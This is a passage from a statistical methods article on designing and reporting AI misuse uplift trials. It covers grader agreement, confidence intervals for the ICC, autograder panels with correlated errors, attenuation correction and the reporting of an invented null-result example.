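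With a correlation of 0.10 between assessors, going from one assessor to three raised power from 40.1% to 55.9%, while going from five to seven added only 3.7 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.90, going from one to three raised power only from 39.6% to 39.7%. Kahan and colleagues conclude that using more than three assessors will rarely help much, since published intraclass correlations tend to be above 0.5.

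That last step is doubtful. In the simulations, the correlation measures how often assessors make the same mistakes, given what really happened to the patient. A published ICC also reflects their agreement on correct answers. Suppose half of all patients have the event and each assessor independently misjudges 10% of them. Two assessors will agree on 82% of patients, for a kappa of 0.64, even though their errors are unrelated. Using three assessors instead of one would then cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. A high ICC can mean that assessors share their errors, in which case a larger panel is wasteful, or that they make few errors.

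*Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency*, a guide to adjudication committees, recommends as many members as feasible, working as independently as possible. It also recommends that each member record a probability instead of a forced yes or no, and that analysts average these probabilities before applying any cut-off. In a misuse trial, graders could estimate the probability that a plan meets the success criterion, which keeps detail that pass/fail votes lose.

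### Scores that follow a discussion

Discussion can reduce each grader's errors, but it also makes the graders' errors more alike. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a committee that follows one dominant member and so acts as a single assessor. In their simulations, discussion helped when it lowered the error rate, but a very large rise in the correlation between members' errors could outweigh a small drop in that rate.

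In the example trial, the average of four independent graders' scores has an error variance of 2.25/4 = 0.56. If discussion raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5 and does nothing else, the variance rises to 1.41, and the average is only as precise as one from 1.6 independent graders. To offset this, discussion would have to reduce the SD of each grader's error from 1.5 points to 0.95.

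An ICC computed after the discussion would make the grading look more reliable even if the errors had not shrunk. If the correlation between graders' errors were 0.5 and the individual errors were unchanged, the single-grader ICC would be 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula would then give 0.92 for the average of four graders, but only 0.62 of the variance in that average would come from real differences in quality. Scores recorded before the meeting, which RAND's Delphi procedure collected, do not have this problem. A team that wants the benefit of discussion can analyze both sets of scores, with one named in advance as primary.

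### Scoring only the promising plans twice

Kahan and colleagues advise against two-stage grading, in which a second expert looks only at what the first one passed. A team may want to do this to save money when most plans are hopeless, but a plan then passes only if both graders pass it, which makes false passes rarer and false fails more common. They found that this approach usually biases the difference between arms more than having the better assessor judge every outcome.

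Their conclusion holds only if the outcome is a difference in rates. Suppose 10% of control plans and 30% of AI-assisted plans should pass, and each grader independently fails 10% of the plans that should pass and passes 10% of the plans that should fail.

| | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved passes | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| One grader for everything | 18% | 34% | 16 points | 1.9 |
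| Second grader for passes only | 9% | 25% | 16 points | 2.8 |

The second stage leaves the difference unchanged but brings the ratio close to its true value. It also reduces the random variation in the pass rates, so the trial needs about 28% fewer participants for the same power, although 26% of the submissions must be graded again. Two-stage grading is therefore useful when passes are rare, provided that the first grader misses few plans that deserve to pass. To ensure this, Kahan and colleagues suggest sending everything that the first assessor cannot definitely rule out to the second stage.

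The approach does not suit mean scores. High scores are partly luck, so averaging in a second score tends to lower them, and this reduces the AI arm's mean more because that arm has more high scores. If the example trial averaged in a second score only for submissions that first received at least 8, the expected uplift would fall from 1 point to 0.94.

### Autograders as extra graders

An autograder (a language model used as a grader) costs almost nothing per submission and exposes nobody to hazardous text, so the cost rule seems to favor using very many of them.

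In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, RAND researchers Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an autograder to score laboratory protocols written by 11 language models. Preliminary checks suggested that it scored as well as human experts, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026) compared five ways of setting up an autograder on four expert-graded datasets of essays, jailbreaks, long biology answers and multistep biology tasks. Giving the model a single rubric worked best, reducing the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale relative to baseline autograders. In some cases it did better than nonexperts in a small pilot, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

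These results support Dev and colleagues' recommendation to replace nonexpert graders with autograders in large model evaluations. They do not show that an autograder can replace an expert in an uplift trial, because the average distance from an expert's score combines errors that matter in a trial with errors that don't. An autograder that gives every plan exactly one point too many would do badly on this measure but give the same uplift estimate as the expert. Another might be closer to the expert on most plans but overrate the AI arm by half a point, which would inflate the uplift estimate. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that autograders favor text from their own model family, so this second error is a real possibility.

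Checking whether an autograder favors one arm takes a lot of expert grading. Suppose the gap between the autograder's and an expert's scores for the same plan has an SD of 2 points. Measuring the autograder's bias toward either arm to within half a point, with 95% confidence, then requires expert scores for 123 submissions per arm, and a trial that can get that many expert scores has little need for the autograder.

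Averaging repeated runs of the same autograder reduces only the error that varies between runs. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a model's ratings of research papers had an ICC of 0.417 between runs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three runs has a reliability of about 0.68. But that average correlated at only 0.204 with the papers' actual standing. Correcting for the remaining randomness would raise the correlation to about 0.25, so most of the error was the same in every run.

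Combining different models helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

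Other researchers have reached similar figures by different methods. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how closely a panel's votes matched the spread of human opinion. On three tasks, a panel of 32 models matched it as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did.

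All three studies used short judgments with a few possible labels, so their exact figures may not apply to graded attack plans. Newer models probably make fewer errors than Kohli's panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the errors they do make may be just as similar. Until someone measures how correlated autograders' errors are on long technical submissions, a planner should count a whole panel of them as two or three graders at most, and as fewer if they all favor the AI arm.

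Autograders could also help experts use their time better. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) distinguishes between using automatic scores to choose which items people label and combining those scores with the human labels. In the second approach, an autograder scores everything, experts score a random sample from each arm, and analysts subtract the average error they find in that arm. This removes bias toward either arm. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no such correction can cut the number of expert labels by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. In the example trial, halving the expert gradings would save less than 5% of the budget if each submission has one grader and a participant costs ten times as much as a grading.

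The first approach can bias a trial's results. Suppose an expert rechecks only the scores that differ by more than three points from those of an autograder that overrates AI-assisted plans. In the AI arm, the rechecked scores will mostly be ones the expert set too low, so correcting them raises the arm's mean. In the control arm, the corrections go both ways and cancel out. The autograder's bias therefore raises the measured uplift, even though every recorded score came from a human expert.

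## Estimating agreement in a small trial and reporting the result

The calculations for sample size and panel size assume that reliability, R, is known. A team has to estimate R from submissions that at least two graders have scored, and a small trial has too few of those to estimate it well.

Suppose two graders score 30 submissions, 15 from each arm, and their consistency ICC is 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. Because the required sample is proportional to 1/R, the trial could need from 1.4 to almost 6 times as many participants as with perfect grading, or between 49 and 209 per arm for the example trial.

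### Calculating the interval

*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods for calculating a confidence interval for the ICC. The most common type adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works poorly because ICC estimates have a skewed distribution. In this case it would give an interval of about 0.23 to 0.77, and the lower limit is too high. A method based on the F distribution performed well in all the simulations with reliabilities of 0.7 or more, and it is exact at any reliability if the scores are normally distributed.

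The F method starts from the ratio of the two mean squares, F = BMS / EMS. With k graders, the limits are

lower limit = (F/Fᵤ − 1) / (F/Fᵤ + k − 1)

upper limit = (F/Fₗ − 1) / (F/Fₗ + k − 1)

Fᵤ and Fₗ are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of an F distribution. For a consistency ICC computed within two arms, this distribution has n − 2 and (n − 2)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, where n is the total number of submissions. With 30 submissions and two graders, both are 28 and Fᵤ is 2.13. An ICC of 0.5 with two graders corresponds to F = 3, so F / Fᵤ is 1.41 and the lower limit is (1.41 − 1) / (1.41 + 1) = 0.17.

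More submissions or more graders narrow the interval:

| Submissions | Graders | Gradings | 95% interval for an ICC of 0.5 | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 49 to 209 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 0.28 to 0.70 | 51 to 127 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 52 to 113 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 0.28 to 0.67 | 53 to 126 |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 0.36 to 0.67 | 54 to 100 |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 57 to 101 |

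The last column assumes the main trial will use one grader per submission. Going from two graders to four helps about as much as going from 30 submissions to 60, and it usually takes less time, because each submission takes a participant hours.

Most misuse trials are too small to estimate agreement precisely. Getting an interval 0.2 wide around an ICC of 0.5 takes about 218 submissions with two graders, or 102 with four, according to a formula from Mondal and colleagues. The example trial needs only 142 submissions with one grader each. The formula is based on the expected width, so many studies that follow it will get a wider interval. For a reliability of 0.7 and two graders, Mondal and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of a sufficiently narrow interval takes 137 submissions instead of 103.

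The absolute-agreement ICC is harder still to estimate, because two graders provide only one comparison of severity, no matter how many submissions they score. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) simulated studies with two to eight graders and up to 100 people. When the variance in severity was at least as large as the residual variance and the ICC was 0.7, no method gave an interval narrower than 0.2. The paper recommends two methods for most cases, including the generalized confidence interval, which simulates many sets of variances that could have produced the data and computes the ICC for each.

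### Planning with an uncertain R

A pilot gives a useful estimate of R only if its submissions resemble those in the trial. They should come from the same kind of participants, with and without AI access, working under the same time limits. Ackerman and colleagues propose reweighting a validation sample to resemble the trial's participants, but this works only if the two samples overlap. If a pilot includes only plans written by biology graduates, for example, researchers cannot reweight it to estimate how consistently experts grade novices' plans.

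In the pilot for *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, raters scored 18 submissions, one from each combination of model and framing. The study used the resulting ICC in a power analysis, which gave a sample size of 54. One submission per combination was a reasonable way to check an automated judge across all of them, but an uplift pilot with one submission per arm could not separate variation within an arm from differences between arms. The pilot was also small. With three raters and 18 submissions, an ICC estimate of 0.5 would have an interval of about 0.2 to 0.75, even if it were calculated without regard to arms.

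Graders can practice on a few submissions and discuss them, but the ICC should exclude those submissions. Each grader then scores the rest alone, and someone who isn't grading locks the scores before any discussion. That person also holds the arm labels, computes the mean squares within each arm and pools them. If the pilot consists of the trial's first submissions, this person should not calculate the difference between the arms, because knowing it could influence decisions about the rest of the trial.

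The team should then plan for a value of R below the estimate. Using the lower end of the 95% interval would increase the example trial from 71 to 209 participants per arm. A less extreme choice is the one-sided 80% lower bound, which would fall below the true R in four out of five repeated pilots. For an ICC of 0.5 estimated from 30 submissions scored by two graders, this bound is 0.37.

| Graders per submission in the trial | Participants per arm if R = 0.50 | Participants per arm if R = 0.37 |
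|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 96 |
| 2 | 53 | 66 |
| 3 | 48 | 56 |
| 4 | 45 | 51 |

Planning for the lower R adds 25 participants per arm with one grader per submission but only six with four graders, so extra graders also protect the trial against a poor estimate of R.

A planner who can state the target uplift in points needs only the SD of the observed scores to calculate the sample size, and a pilot estimates that SD more precisely than it estimates R. With 30 pilot submissions and an observed SD of 2.12 points, the 95% interval for the SD implies 45 to 130 participants per arm, instead of 49 to 209. The planner would still need R to choose the number of graders.

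### A worked null result

Suppose the protocol of an invented trial names one point as the smallest uplift that would matter. Fifteen participants per arm hand in plans, and two blinded graders independently score every plan on a 10-point scale. Each pair below gives grader A's score and then grader B's:

| Arm | Scores |
|---|---|
| Control | 3/2, 2/3, 4/2, 5/2, 3/4, 6/2, 4/5, 5/5, 7/4, 4/7, 7/5, 8/5, 6/8, 9/6, 8/9 |
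| AI | 3/2, 2/4, 5/2, 4/5, 5/4, 7/3, 6/4, 4/7, 6/5, 5/7, 8/5, 6/7, 8/6, 9/8, 9/9 |

The simplest analysis averages the two scores for each plan and compares the arms. The control plans average 5.0 and the AI-assisted plans 5.5, with an SD of 1.85 within arms. The standard error of the difference is 1.85 × √(2/15) = 0.68. With 28 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 2.05 standard errors either side of the 0.5-point difference, from −0.9 to 1.9. The p-value is 0.47.

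Treating the 60 scores as 60 independent observations would wrongly reduce the standard error to 0.55, because two scores for one plan contain less information than one score for each of two plans.

A mixed model uses the individual scores without this mistake:

Xᵢⱼ = μ + β × AIᵢ + tᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

AIᵢ is 1 for a plan from the AI arm and 0 for a control plan, so β is the uplift. The other terms are the same as in the model of a single score, except that μ is now the control arm's mean. The term tᵢ accounts for the similarity between two scores for the same plan. With these data, the model gives the same uplift and standard error as averaging, because both graders scored every plan.

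The mixed model is more useful when some plans have only one score, since it can estimate severity from the plans that both graders scored and weight the others appropriately. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), a randomized experiment in which people interpreted poems with or without AI interpretations, two graders attended two-hour training sessions and then independently scored the responses of 70 participants, 17.5% of the total, drawn equally from the three arms. The study's mixed model had a random effect for each participant but no grader effect. Adding one would have allowed for a difference in severity between the two graders.

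That experiment reported an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.76, above a recommended threshold of 0.70. But if each participant counts as one unit and the graders were equally severe, the 95% interval is about 0.64 to 0.84, so the true reliability may be below the threshold.

In the invented trial, the variance of the plans' average scores within arms is 3.43, so BMS is 2 × 3.43 = 6.86. The difference between the graders' scores has a variance of 4.57 within arms, and EMS is half that, or 2.29. The ratio of BMS to EMS is 3, which gives a consistency ICC of 0.50 for a single grader, with the interval of 0.17 to 0.73 calculated earlier. For the average of two graders, which the trial analyzed, the ICC is 0.67, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.84.

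Grader A's scores were on average 0.7 points higher than grader B's, a difference that cancels out when the groups are compared. The two graders measured uplifts of 0.4 and 0.6 points, a smaller gap than residual disagreement alone would typically produce. With only two graders, though, this is weak evidence that other experts would measure a similar uplift.

### Correcting d when R is uncertain

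The observed d is 0.5 / 1.85 = 0.27, with a 95% interval of about −0.45 to 0.99. Each score is the average of two graders, so a correction for attenuation would use the reliability of that average, 0.67. Dividing by √0.67 gives a corrected d of 0.33, with an interval of −0.55 to 1.21.

The correction leaves p unchanged and recovers no lost power, because it adds no information about the difference between the arms.

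The interval of −0.55 to 1.21 is still too narrow because it assumes the reliability, R, is exactly 0.67. To include the uncertainty in R, the analyst can simulate many pairs of mean squares and mean differences that are consistent with the data, compute the true d for each, and take the middle 95% of those values. For the invented trial, this gives roughly −0.6 to 1.3.

Ignoring the uncertainty in R can make the confidence interval for the corrected result much too narrow. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, simulated corrected correlations with samples of 50 to 400. A standard method that treats reliability as known produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 82% of the time on average. The problem may be milder for d, because correcting it requires one reliability and correcting a correlation requires two.

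When R is close to zero, the correction can fail altogether. If the true single-grader reliability were 0.2, about one in seven studies with 30 submissions and two graders would estimate an ICC of zero or less, making it impossible to divide by its square root. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) describes a similar failure with two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network. In 70 of 100 image classes, the usual correction gave correlations with an absolute value above 1, which is impossible.

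Li and Ni propose correcting only when the reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper confidence bound of each reliability instead of its estimate. With 50 units, three measurements of each and a reliability of 0.2 for their average, this rule resulted in no correction 87% of the time. With 500 units, its mean squared error was less than half that of the uncorrected estimate.

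Their rule is designed to avoid exaggerated estimates, and in the invented trial it would give a corrected d of about 0.30 instead of 0.33. But researchers reporting a null result in a misuse trial also need to show how large an uplift the trial might have missed, and using a high value of R makes that figure too small. The upper limit of 1.3 is more informative here because it allows for a low R.

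### What to write instead of "no significant uplift"

A full statement of the invented trial's result could read:

> Participants with AI access scored 0.5 points higher than those without on a 10-point rubric (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.9; 15 participants per arm). Two blinded graders independently scored every submission. Within arms, the consistency ICC was 0.50 for one grader (0.17 to 0.73) and 0.67 for the average of two (0.29 to 0.84). The trial did not rule out an uplift as large as 1.9 points (a true d of about 1.3), so it could not determine whether AI access provides the one-point uplift that the protocol defined as important.

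The interval for the ICC belongs in the statement even though the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires only a statistic.

"No significant uplift" would also be true of this small trial, but it could equally describe a trial that had nearly settled the question. Suppose another trial has 1,500 participants per arm, the same grading and a difference of 0.05 points. Its p-value is 0.46, almost the same as the small trial's 0.47, but its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.18 points. Only the large trial rules out a one-point uplift, as measured by its graders.

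The invented trial's upper limit of 1.9 points already includes the effect of random grading noise, so increasing it to allow for unreliable graders would count that noise twice. Based on the ICC, perfect grading would have narrowed the margin of error from 1.4 points to 1.1, which is still too wide to exclude a one-point uplift. With the same two graders, the trial would have needed 54 participants per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point uplift if AI access had no effect.

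Researchers can also mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference when they check their graders for bias. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, a language model gave scores 4.9 points higher than human raters, who agreed only modestly with one another (ICC = 0.47). The model's bias did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.18 and p = 0.12 on the two tasks), and the paper concludes that the bias did not distort its estimates of the treatment effect. The p-values alone do not support that conclusion. An interval for the difference in bias between conditions would show how much of the measured effect the grader could have caused.

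### When a study did not publish its agreement

Methods that address measurement error generally need validation data or repeated measurements (Shaw, 2026, *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*). If a published study provides neither, a reader can still repeat the correction for a range of plausible reliabilities.

The RAND study of attack plans, for example, described its graders as in "general agreement". Its plans from LLM teams scored 0.22 points lower for viability, with an interval of −1.25 to +0.80, and the SD within arms was 0.89. The upper limit for the observed d is therefore about 0.80 / 0.89 = 0.90. Dividing by √R gives the corresponding limit for the true d:

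| Assumed R of viability scores | Implied SD of one grader's residual disagreement | Corrected d | Upper limit for true d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 points | −0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 points | −0.29 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | −0.35 | 1.27 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 points | −0.45 | 1.64 |

The second column is calculated as if viability were the average of eight independent scores, and it helps show which reliabilities are plausible. With an R of 0.3, the difference between two experts' scores for the same plan would have an SD of about 3 points on a 9-point scale, which few people would call general agreement. The lower rows are therefore less likely, although this column is less accurate if the panel's discussion made the experts' errors more alike.

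It is better to borrow the SD of residual disagreement from another study than to borrow its ICC, which also depends on how varied that study's submissions were. If the other study used the same rubric and similar graders, the reader can calculate R from the borrowed SD, σₑ, and the SD of the published scores:

R = 1 − σₑ² / (k × SD²)

Here k is the number of graders whose scores the study averaged. The result can be badly wrong if the published study's submissions were harder to judge.

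Pass rates need a different method because no single correction factor removes the effect of noise on them. One option is simulation-extrapolation, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (2021) applies to random error. Adapting it to graded plans would mean adding noise to the scores in several steps, recording how the pass rates change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. A reader would need the individual scores and an assumption about how noisy they already are.

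Changing the assumed R does not alter the RAND study's p-value or its upper limit of 0.80 points. It also does not account for grading errors that favor one arm, which can shift the interval. If the graders underrated the LLM teams' plans by half a point relative to the others, the corrected interval would be −0.75 to +1.30 points, which would no longer exclude a one-point uplift.
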